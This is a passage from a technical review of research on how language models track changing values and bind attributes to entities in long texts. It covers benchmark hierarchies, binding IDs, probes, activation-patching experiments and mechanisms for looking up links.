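Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, describe four levels of difficulty. Each problem has 2 to 16 variables and a list of instructions that assign values to them, and the model has to work out the final values. The names in the first column and the hospital ward examples are simplifications, and the second column gives the paper's mathematical terms.

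| Level | Term in the paper | What an instruction does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | r-trivial | Repeats the value a variable already has | Ward 1 has 12 patients |
| Overwritten values | aperiodic | Replaces the old value with a new one | Ward 1 now has 15 patients |
| Running totals | soluble | Changes the old value by some amount | Ward 1 has three more patients |
| Swaps | general finite | Exchanges the values of two variables, or sets a new one | Wards 1 and 2 exchange patients |

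If a variable's value never changes, a model can copy any value the text gives for it. If the value is overwritten, as in Wang and Sun's test, the model has to find the latest one. With running totals and swaps, the final value may not appear next to the variable anywhere in the text, so the model has to work it out from a chain of earlier instructions.

The researchers generate a problem with swaps and then turn it into the other three versions. To get the version with overwritten values, for example, they replace each swap with the plain values it would have produced. All four versions have the same number of variables and the assignments in the same positions. If a model solves the version with fixed values but fails the one with overwritten values, the changes in value must be the cause, not the length of the list.

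Each problem also comes in six formats with the same logic. An instruction can appear as a line of code, as "Enter 38 in cell A1", as an order to paint a cube ivory, as a person entering a canteen, as a status light changing colour, or as a RULER-style sentence about a magic number.

The format of the problems greatly affected accuracy. Small models that Petty and colleagues trained were nearly perfect on fixed values in the RULER format, but on the same problems in the spreadsheet format they barely beat the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. The values in these problems never change, so difficulty with updates can't explain the drop. A model with 7 billion parameters also handled long lists better in the RULER format.

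The paper doesn't establish why. RULER has been public since 2024, so models may have been trained on similar sentences. The names may also matter, since "hollow" and "golden" are easier to tell apart than cells A1 and B1. A good score on RULER doesn't show that a model can keep track of the same links in a spreadsheet.

Petty and colleagues' main results for these models also use each model's best score on any of the six formats, which makes them more favourable than an average would be. Even so, two 7-billion-parameter models from Ai2's Olmo 3 family solved only about 90% of the problems with overwritten values. On swaps, all the models in this group scored at chance, even with short lists.

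The researchers also tested four much stronger models from September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These had to write out the final values instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on fixed and overwritten values. On running totals and swaps, their accuracy fell as the input got longer and collapsed somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

That collapse may have little to do with mixing up entities. In a list of overwritten values, only the last instruction for each variable matters, so a model can misread most of the earlier ones and still answer correctly. With running totals, a single mistake can carry through to the end. In the median problem with running totals or swaps, about three-quarters of the steps could change the final answer if a value there were changed, compared with 8% at the two easier levels. A model that gets each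 step right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

For most documents, the two easier levels are more relevant. A clinical trial report gives its sample size directly, and a Treasury statement prints the total for the year. Running totals and swaps more closely resemble a list of share transfers, or a record of who occupied which office after a series of moves. An ordinary program can handle such lists if their format is fixed. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a simple text pattern found the two swapped items in each line, and a second program carried out the swaps. Together they solved all 15 test documents, and 1,000 swaps took less than a millisecond.

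The good results on overwritten values suggest that leading models have become better at ignoring old values since Wang and Sun's tests in 2025. But the two tests aren't equivalent, because StateBench has at most 16 variables and Wang and Sun asked for up to 46.

StateBench also shows that length alone can cause errors. Petty and colleagues trained small models from scratch on lists of 8 to 256 instructions, then tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Models that rely only on attention learned the task with fixed values well but failed on longer lists. One version failed as soon as lists exceeded the longest in training, and another held up to about ten times that length. Longer lists in this task repeat the same values for the same variables, so they add no new values to confuse. Models with a different design, which update a running memory as they read, had no such trouble with fixed values,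 overwritten values or running totals. The limit therefore depends partly on the model's design and partly on the lengths used in training.

### Telling the causes apart

In a real document, several of these difficulties usually occur together, because a longer report tends to describe more trials, put more pages between related facts and include more revised figures. To find out which of these lowers a model's score, someone would have to change one thing at a time. With the invented report on drugs A and B, the tests could look like this:

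| Change to the report or the question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Add 50 pages of unrelated text after the two trials | Length |
| Put those 50 pages between drug A's name and its odds ratio | Distance |
| Add 50 pages about other drug trials after the two trials | Competitors |
| Put 50 pages of older results for drugs A and B before the final ones | Changing values |
| Use the report with unrelated text, but ask for every value at once | Number of links |

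The first version is the baseline. The other versions are equally long, so a lower score on one of them must have a cause other than length. Seekr's test had no such baseline, and the Treasury statements it added from other years brought in both competitors and length. A prompt with equally long, unrelated documents would have shown how much of the drop came from length.

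## How does a model record which attribute belongs to which entity?

Experiments on open models suggest that a model gives each entity an internal tag based on the order in which entities are mentioned, and gives the entity's attributes a matching tag. When a question names the entity, the model looks up the attribute with the matching tag. Most of the evidence comes from short generated texts with two to seven entities, so it is unclear how far this account holds for a 40-page report.

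### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) began this line of work with *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave models texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." A model asked which city Bob lives in should answer Bangkok. Most of their experiments used LLaMA 30B, a model from early 2023.

They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, which they call a *binding ID*. The first person and the first country get one tag, and the second person and the second country get another, whoever and whatever they are. The activation at each word then depends on only two things, the content of the word and its tag:

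| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| Alice | Γ_E(Alice, 1) |
| France | Γ_A(France, 1) |
| Bob | Γ_E(Bob, 2) |
| Thailand | Γ_A(Thailand, 2) |

The function Γ_E(e, k) gives the activation for an entity *e* with tag *k*, and Γ_A(a, k) does the same for an attribute *a*. To answer the question about Bob, the model finds that Bob has tag 2 and looks for the country with tag 2.

A model could store the link in simpler ways. The activation at "France" might contain Alice's name, or the model might rely on the words' positions in the text. Feng and Steinhardt tested both possibilities with *activation patching*, which replaces some activations in one run of a model with activations from another. If the answer changes, the replaced activations must have affected it.

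Suppose a second text starts with Carol, who lives in the capital of Japan. Feng and Steinhardt replace the activation at "France" in the first text with the one at "Japan" and leave everything else unchanged. If the activation encodes that Japan belongs to Carol, the model should no longer find a country for Alice. If it encodes only "Japan, tag 1", the model should answer Tokyo for Alice and still answer Bangkok for Bob. They call this second prediction *factorizability*, and their results agreed with it. Likewise, when they replaced a person's activation, the model linked the new person to the old one's country.

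The other prediction, *position independence*, is that the link should hold even if the activations swap positions. These models apply position information separately at every layer, so researchers can change where an activation appears to be without changing its content. When they swapped the positions of Alice's and Bob's activations, the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because a country that appeared later in the text became a more likely answer whoever the question was about.

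Feng and Steinhardt treat this preference for later countries as a bias and correct for it in their accuracy scores. The correction is reasonable for testing how the model stores links, but users get uncorrected answers, in which the bias could favour a wrong value.

### Exchanging the tags

The tags turn out to behave like vectors that the model adds to the content:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

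Here *f* represents the content and *b* the tag. If this is right, averaging the activations of the first and second countries separately over many texts with different countries, then subtracting the first average from the second, cancels out the content and leaves the difference between the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two tags. They did the same for the people.

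| Tags exchanged | Answers about the first person that match the text | Answers about the second person that match the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging only one set of tags swaps the answers, putting Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging both sets makes the tags match again and restores the correct answers. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher, so the effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size.

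A tag can also link more than two items. In one test, each sentence gave a name, a country and a hobby, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts", and the exchanges worked almost perfectly whichever of the three the question asked for. The three items resemble the fields of a small record, although each text contained very few records.

The exchanges worked better in larger models, and tags from one task often worked in another. With three people in the text, tags from a task about food gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own tags and about 33% for guessing.

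Models don't always use this mechanism. In a multiple-choice task, Tulu 13B stored each option's letter directly with the option's text instead of using a shared tag. Long attributes are also harder to study. When the attribute was a whole sentence from a biography, replacing the activation at its first token did not transfer the attribute, because the information was spread over many tokens. Many values in real documents, such as a description of a trial's patients, are just as long.

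Whether a model develops binding IDs seems to depend more on its training than on its design. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a task that links entities to attributes. Whether the networks developed binding IDs depended on how varied the training data were. Signs of the mechanism appeared even in simple networks without attention.

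### The tag as a place in a list

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) looks more closely at what the tag contains. Its test texts list seven objects and the box that holds each one. In one text, Box Z holds the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box Z contains the".

They collected the activations at the box names in these final sentences and applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction matched the order of the boxes. They call a box's place in this order its *ordering ID*.

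To find out whether the model uses this information, they pushed the activation for Box Z along the direction in equal steps. If the direction represents order, each step should make the model name the next object in the list. One example gave these answers:

| Steps | Expected object | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
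| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The model repeated "map" because each place in the list corresponds to a stretch of the line, not a single point. One step may therefore stay within the same stretch or jump over the next one. In another example, the model skipped an object and named the one after it twice.

The direction represents the order in which the boxes are mentioned, not how far into the text they appear. Adding filler words at the start of a text shifts every later token but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. In such texts, an activation's position along the direction correlated strongly with the order of the boxes and hardly at all with the number of filler words.

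However, the ordering ID doesn't record the link itself. When the text mentioned objects and boxes without saying what was in which box, their places on the line still followed the order of mention almost as closely as when it did. An object and a box can therefore have matching ordering IDs even if the text doesn't link them, so something else in the model must register the wording that links them.

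The same pattern appeared in several other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this reliance on order, regardless of content, as a common finding about language models. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that using order is only one of three mechanisms models use to look up a link.

### Reading facts from activations

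Patching shows that a tag affects the answer. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to read complete facts from the activations without asking the model anything. They used Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, and texts that each gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, for a total of six facts.

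The method uses *probes*, simple classifiers that are each trained to detect one kind of information in activations, for example names or countries. A probe compares the activation at a token with a typical direction for each value it can detect, such as "Italy" or "Japan", and outputs the best match, or "none" if nothing matches. The probes identify the names and countries in a text, but not which name goes with which country.

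To link attributes to people, Feng and colleagues looked for the part of the activation that holds the tags. They first erased the difference between the two people's tags, so the model could only guess which attribute belonged to whom. Then they calculated which changes to the activations would restore the right answers. The 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap which attributes the model linked to each of two people. The method assigns each country, occupation or food to the person whose activation is most similar along these directions.

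The researchers trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories with the same kinds of facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each fact.

| Text | All six facts right, model's answers | All six facts right, probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 97% |
| Stories | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 40% | 26% |

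Most of the probes' errors on the stories were probably not binding errors. The four probes identified all the names, countries, occupations and foods in 99%, 92%, 88% and 85% of the stories, respectively. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories. The actual figure was 55%, which suggests that the method found the right items but linked them wrongly in very roughly 13% of stories.

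The probes can also be right when the model's output is wrong. When the prompt began with an instruction to always answer the opposite, the model's answers were right on all six facts in only 7% of the template texts, while the probes were still right in 98%. The probes evidently detect what the model recorded from the text, regardless of how it answers.

With three people in the text, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third. But swapping their activations along the same 50 directions still swapped their links, so the model did distinguish them and the measure was too noisy to show it. A probe's failure to find a link is therefore weak evidence that the link is missing.

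### A grid of entities and relations

Real records have several attributes per entity, and a single index per entity doesn't distinguish between them. In 2026 Dai and colleagues extended their earlier work to texts with three entities and four relations each. One of these texts contains the following facts about three products:

| | 1. Manufactured in | 2. Designed in | 3. Exported to | 4. Banned in |
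|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boot | Mexico | Jordan | Turkey | India |
| 2. Radio | Japan | Brazil | France | Canada |
| 3. Chair | Sweden | Argentina | Australia | Spain |

The model gets the facts as a short story rather than in this form. In the story, which GPT-4o mini wrote, the boot catches everyone's attention at a market and the radio can't be sold in Canada. The question is whether the activation at "France" still contains the coordinates (2, 3), for the second entity and third relation.

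The researchers used *partial least squares regression*, which, unlike principal component analysis, uses known labels. It finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with those labels, here the row and column numbers. In both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, two to five directions were enough to predict these numbers almost perfectly. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, from about layer 10 to 20. Plotted along the two main directions, the activations formed a rough grid, with entities ordered along one axis and relations along the other. Dai and colleagues call this a *cell-based binding representation*.

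A readable grid doesn't prove that the model uses it, so they moved activations across it. If *W* is the projection that turns an activation *h* into a position on the grid, the activation after the move is

$$h^* = h + \alpha\, W^\top (p - Wh)$$

where *p* is the target position and α sets the size of the move. The change affects only the directions that make up the grid and leaves the rest of the activation as it was.

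In one text, Sean lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question takes the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", and the answer is Berlin. The question doesn't mention living anywhere, so the model can't find the answer by matching the wording. The researchers moved the activation at "Berlin" to many points on the grid and recorded how strongly the model favoured Berlin at each point. They did the same for the other attributes. Each attribute scored highest within its own cell, and its score fell smoothly with distance from the centre.

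They could also change the question's coordinates. Shifting the activation at "Perm" in the question by one column lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of Jose's value in the next column. Shifting the activation at "Jose" by one row favoured the next person's value.

Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy significantly, and larger disturbances reduced it more. Because any large disturbance might damage a model's answers, the researchers also disturbed the activations along random directions as a control, and this had little or no effect.

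The grid remained readable when the story returned to an entity only after mentioning the others, and when some facts were missing or in a different order. In 13 further arrangements, where the entities had different sets of relations, the coordinates explained about 95% of the variation the method was meant to predict.

It depends on more than order, however. Some texts linked a man to four jobs, two he held and two he disliked. The jobs he held lay close together on the grid, as did the ones he disliked, so relations with similar meanings seem to get similar coordinates.

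### From generated stories to real documents

The method has had only a limited test on real text. Dai and colleagues applied it to Re-DocRED, a standard collection of documents in which people have marked the relations between entities. The coordinates were easier to read in documents that closely resembled the training examples. The researchers didn't move any activations in this test, so it shows only that the information can be present, not that the models rely on it.

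Even among the generated texts, a projection trained on one topic, such as countries, often worked poorly on another, such as jobs, though correcting for the change of topic improved the results. A tool that monitors links in clinical reports would therefore probably need adjusting to work on financial ones.

The grid is also much smaller, with 12 cells, while the median medical paper in Tan and D'Souza's first study had 35 effect sizes, each with its own variables and conditions. Dai and colleagues don't explain how a model decides which items get an index, and that decision is harder in a paper that mentions hundreds of things.

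These experiments need access to a model's activations, so they cover only open models. The grid results come from models with 8 billion parameters, but there is some evidence from newer and larger ones. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) reports that who did what to whom could be read almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. None of these results show how the leading closed models of late 2026 store links.

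### Which errors would blurred tags cause?

If long documents make neighbouring tags harder to tell apart, some binding errors should be more common than others. None of these studies tested this on long documents, so the predictions below are inferences from their results.

Suppose a report describes ten drug trials in order and gives two odds ratios for each, one for all patients and one for those over 65. If the model represents the entity indices imprecisely, wrong values for the fifth trial should come mostly from the fourth or sixth. If the mix-ups were random, only two of every nine wrong values would come from those two trials. If the relation indices are imprecise, the model should give the right trial's odds ratio for the wrong group of patients. Tan and D'Souza call this kind of error binding drift, and the similar meanings of the two attributes should make it more likely. Errors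 in both indices at once should be rarer.

Some evidence suggests that close tags cause confusion. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly identical tags, LLaMA 13B's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, and it recovered once the tags were far enough apart. In the box experiments, small pushes sometimes left the answer unchanged or skipped an object. On the grid, the scores of neighbouring attributes overlapped, and in some texts certain cells did not appear. Dai and colleagues attribute the missing cells largely to reducing the activations to two dimensions, so the model itself may have kept those cells apart.

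In all these cases, researchers had altered the activations. No one has yet shown that a long document brings tags closer together without such changes. Wang and Sun's tests with updated values fit the idea only when there were few updates, and even then the models confused successive values of one key rather than values of neighbouring entities.

If a model's wrong values often come from the next row of a table, the cause could be either the order of the rows or their closeness in the text. Putting unrelated text between the rows would increase the distance without changing the order. If the errors still came mainly from the rows just before and after, that would suggest the model uses an order index to link values to entities.

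Blurred tags would not explain role reversals, because neither variable in a reversal has come from a neighbouring cell. The grid experiments gave each item a fixed role as entity or attribute. Dai and colleagues note that they did not study how a model assigns indices when an item switches roles, as a variable does when it is the outcome of one analysis and the predictor in the next.

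## How does a model look up a link, and why does this get harder with more entities?

To answer a question at the end of a text, a model has to get from a word in the question to a value many tokens earlier. Experiments on open models suggest that it combines three methods, using the fact's position in the list, the word named in the question, and a pointer straight to the answer. Position works well for the first and last facts but is imprecise for those in the middle, and increasingly so as the list grows. If facts change partway through the text, the models in these experiments seem to work out the changes only when they reach the question, rather than keeping an up-to-date record as they read.

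### Leaving an address for later

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic lookup step a *lookback*. Because a model processes the text before the question that follows it, it stores an *address* next to each piece of information that may matter later (the *payload*), rather than preparing every possible answer. When the question comes, the model forms a *pointer* that matches one of the addresses, and attention uses the match to fetch the payload.

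In the stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model answers a question about a drink in two lookbacks. It first uses the character and the container to find the drink's place in the order of mention, such as second. It then uses that place to retrieve the word for the drink, such as "coffee".

The researchers checked this in Llama 3 70B by replacing the activation at the last token with one from another story, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they patched it in after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activation held the word itself. When they patched it in between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. "Beer" was not the right answer to either story's question, so at those layers the activation must have held the drink's position in the order rather than the word.

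### Three ways to find the answer

A list of two drinks has no middle, so it can't show how well place works in a longer list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 *groups*, where a group is a clause such as "Ann loves ale". They distinguish three mechanisms by what the model carries to the end of the question:

| Mechanism | What the model carries | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The group's place in the list | The group at that place |
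| Lexical | The word that the question names | The group that contains the word |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer | The answer itself |

All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers wrote pairs of texts in which each leads to a different word. In their example, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves.

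They take the activation at the last token of the second text, just before the model fetches the answer, and patch it into the run on the original text. The model's answer then depends on what that activation carries:

| What the activation carries | Answer after patching | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Second group" | jam | Joe and jam are second in the original |
| "Ann" | ale | Ann loves ale in the original |
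| A pointer to "pie" | pie | The original also contains "pie" |
| Nothing the model uses | tea | The original answer stays the same |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the correct answer to the second text, so the activation might contain the finished answer instead of a pointer. To test this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", a word that the original doesn't contain. The model then did not answer "cod". This is the expected result if the activation held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod". The model could therefore give a word from outside the text, which means the earlier activation did hold a pointer.

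### Why a pointer is necessary

Some questions, such as "Who loves tea?", require the reflexive mechanism. In "Tim loves tea", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea". Attention can't reach later words, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", and a search for "tea" won't match it.

The model can get around this by copying a pointer to "Tim" onto the later word "tea" while it reads. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the first "tea" and follows it back to "Tim". It doesn't need this pointer to answer "What does Tim love?", because the activation at "tea" can already contain "Tim".

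Blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B supported this account. For questions whose answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when the question's word could not attend to its earlier occurrence or the token after it. For questions that suit the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% when the question's word could not attend to any of the entities in the list.

In the invented drug report, a model can use the lexical mechanism to answer "How many patients did drug B's trial have?" if the drug's name comes before the number. It needs a pointer to answer "Which trial had 210 patients?" A model may therefore answer one question correctly and the other wrongly, although both concern the same link.

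### The middle of the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine 2024 models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, their instruments and their styles. They also tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on eight more tasks, including ones about laboratory experiments and sports events.

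With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the patched model's answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. The reflexive and lexical mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last.

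Some answers matched none of the three mechanisms. These clustered around the group that the positional mechanism pointed to and became rarer with distance from it. For example, if the activation carried "tenth group", the model might answer from the ninth or eleventh. We would expect this pattern if neighbouring tags are hard to tell apart.

The researchers also ran a probe on activations they had not altered. It easily identified whether an item belonged to the first or last group, but it often confused the middle groups with one another. This confusion grew as the researchers raised the number of groups from 5 to 20.

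The 20% comes from a patching experiment that makes the mechanisms point to different answers, which rarely happens in ordinary text, so it isn't a success rate. When position and one of the other two mechanisms pointed to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer. Imprecise position information does no harm if the word or the pointer still identifies the right group.

Real documents may lack that safeguard. Each entity in these lists occurred in only one group, but a clinical paper may mention drug A in the main analysis, two subgroups and a table of side effects. The words "drug A" then match several groups, so the model has to use other words or position to find the right one. The experiments didn't test this case, but binding errors are probably most common there.

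### A formula for the mixture

To see how the mechanisms combine, the researchers built a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve around *i*_P, so neighbouring groups also gain some score. Its width σ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each affect the score of only one group, because **1** equals one for that group and zero for all others. The weights *w* set the strength of each mechanism.

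With 20 groups there are 8,000 combinations of *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R. The researchers ran 150 patches for each combination on Gemma 2 2B, averaged the resulting probabilities, and used 70% of the data to fit the formula. They then compared its predictions with the rest, using a measure that is 1 when two probability distributions are identical:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
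|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chance for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, which the paper describes as 95% agreement. The comparison uses averages over many patches, so this figure doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

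Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress the contrast between their full formula and the older view that models rely on position alone, which scores 0.44 on average. That version puts all the probability on one group, which greatly lowers its score on this measure. A position-only version that spreads the probability over nearby groups scores 0.69 to 0.84, so much of the older view's failure comes from treating position as exact. The other two mechanisms explain most of the remaining gap. The full formula did about as well on Qwen2.5 7B, scoring 0.92 to 0.95.

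### More entities or more text?

Position became less reliable in the middle of the list as the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20. Since more groups also make the text longer, they padded the shorter lists with filler until they were as long as the list of 20. The padded lists behaved much like the same lists without padding, so the number of groups, rather than the length of the text, was the main cause.

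In another test on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, using phrases such as "this is a known fact". The mixture of mechanisms changed little until the text was about ten times its original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the model relied a little more on position even though the positional information became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the activations carried almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

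As the researchers suggest, this may help explain why models overlook items in the middle of long texts. The filler contained nothing to link, and 10,000 tokens is shorter than the average research paper in Tan and colleagues' collection. But results from a model with 2 billion parameters are weak evidence of how current models handle that length.

### Crowded addresses

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why models have trouble with facts in the middle of a list. Zhou gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from one fact to another. Averaging the change over many lists gave a vector for each switch, such as from the first fact to the second.

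Adding that vector while the model answered a question about a new list often changed the answer to the one in the list's second fact. With lists of four facts, this worked 84% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors worked at most 0.01% of the time. The activation reflects the fact's place in the list rather than the name's. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", for example, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the two places differed like this, the activation was closer to the typical one for the fact's place than for the name's place in 96 to 99% of cases.

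The addresses of later facts lie closer together, while the first is the easiest to reach. Zhou shows why spacing matters with a simple model. Suppose random noise with standard deviation σ shifts the activation in every direction, and the model reads whichever of *n* addresses is nearest. If the right address is at distance *d* from its closest neighbour, the chance of reading the right fact lies between two bounds:

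$$1 - (n-1)\,\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) \;\le\; P(\text{right fact}) \;\le\; 1 - \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Φ̄(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. Halving *d* from 6σ to 3σ lowers the upper bound from 99.9% to 93%. Extra facts can therefore do harm both by adding neighbours and by bringing them closer.

The lexical mechanism may still play a role, although Zhou concludes that models find facts by order of mention rather than by name. The lists in the main tests had only four facts, and position works best in short lists. The low success rate in Llama also means that other mechanisms could be involved.

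*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many links a model can hold before recall breaks down. Each model read a list assigning a one-word task to each entity, then some distracting text, then a question about one of the entities. The paper defines capacity as the number of links at which recall has fallen halfway from its level with a single link to chance. In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.82, so doubling a model's size would raise its capacity by about 77%.

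Model size isn't the only factor, though. In a coarser test, the older Pythia models broke down at 3 to 6 links whether they had 410 million or 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 broke down at 3 links with 0.5 billion parameters, reached the test's maximum of 24 with 3 billion, and broke down at 16 with 7 billion. These results don't give a figure for the leading models of late 2026, which are far larger and were trained differently.

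### Newer designs rely less on position

The balance between the mechanisms also depends on a model's design. *Positional encoding* provides the attention mechanism with information about where tokens are. The models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested use the same kind of encoding, RoPE, in every layer. Many newer models vary the encoding between layers. For example, some layers attend only to nearby tokens, while others attend to the whole text with less positional information or none.

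In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 open models with 20 entities per text. In all 13 models with the older design, position accounted for more answers than either other mechanism. In all nine with newer designs, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the lexical or reflexive mechanism accounted for the most. Position's share of the answers attributed to the three mechanisms ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4.

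Other differences between these models could have caused the shift, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared models of 665 million parameters that had the same training but different positional encoding. One used RoPE in every layer. Another used it only in layers that attend to nearby tokens and had no positional encoding in the rest. A probe identified an item's place in the list 95% of the time in the first model and 83% in the second, but it identified the associated word 99% of the time in both.

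These two models had different strengths on inputs of 16,000 tokens:

| Task | RoPE in every layer | RoPE in local layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Return all values for one key | 35% | 81% |
| Return the values of several keys | 35% | 86% |
| Pick one of four keys that share no words | 97% | 88% |
| Pick one of four keys that share two of four words | 85% | 57% |
| Pick one of four keys that share three of four words | 71% | 53% |

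The newer design scored higher overall on RULER, at 58% against 47%, so someone choosing a model by that score would pick the one that is worse at telling similar keys apart. A model needs to do this to keep "drug A, patients over 65" separate from "drug A, patients under 65" in a paper. The controlled comparison covers only very small models, so much larger ones may not have this weakness.

### When facts change

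So far, every link has stayed the same throughout the text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied texts in which links change. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives up to 12 instructions to put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The model then has to name the contents of one box. Most of the experiments used CodeLlama 13B (2023) and Llama 3.1 70B (2024).

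Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts once it is clear which box the question is about, rather than keeping a running record of what every box contains. If it kept such a record, probes at the last token should be able to find the box of every object. In CodeLlama, they did so for less than 30% of the objects in the text, where chance is about 12%. Other probes only had to detect whether an object was in the box that the question was about, and they were right almost 90% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results.

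The 90% figure overstates the contrast, because most objects are not in the box in question and a probe can score well by usually predicting that an object is absent. When the probes predicted that an object was in the box, they were right 57% of the time, and they found 63% of the objects that were there. These figures were much lower, at 13% and 29%, for the box numbers in the instructions, where the model might also have stored a running record.

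Once it reaches the question, the model appears to combine the instructions in parallel. If it worked through the changes in order, earlier contents of the box should be readable in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones, but the researchers found no such sequence.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that other language models can learn mechanisms that track changing states. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had less need to do this because each instruction names the object, so the answer is always a word the model can copy from the text.

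Removal works in a particularly fragile way. The model seems to attach a "remove tag" to the object, which makes it a less likely answer for any box. When the researchers erased the tag at the object's name, the object often reappeared in the answer. Erasing the information at the box number had no such effect. In the original test, this shortcut does no harm because each object is in only one box. The researchers therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where it should fail. The last two columns give the share of texts in which the model wrongly dropped the object:

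| Situation | Example | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction names the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

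The second situation is the clearer binding error, because the model applies a change to the wrong box. The first is less clear, because the instruction makes no sense and a reader might assume it meant Box 3. In both, erasing the tag brought the object back in 59 to 74% of the failures, so the tag was a main cause.

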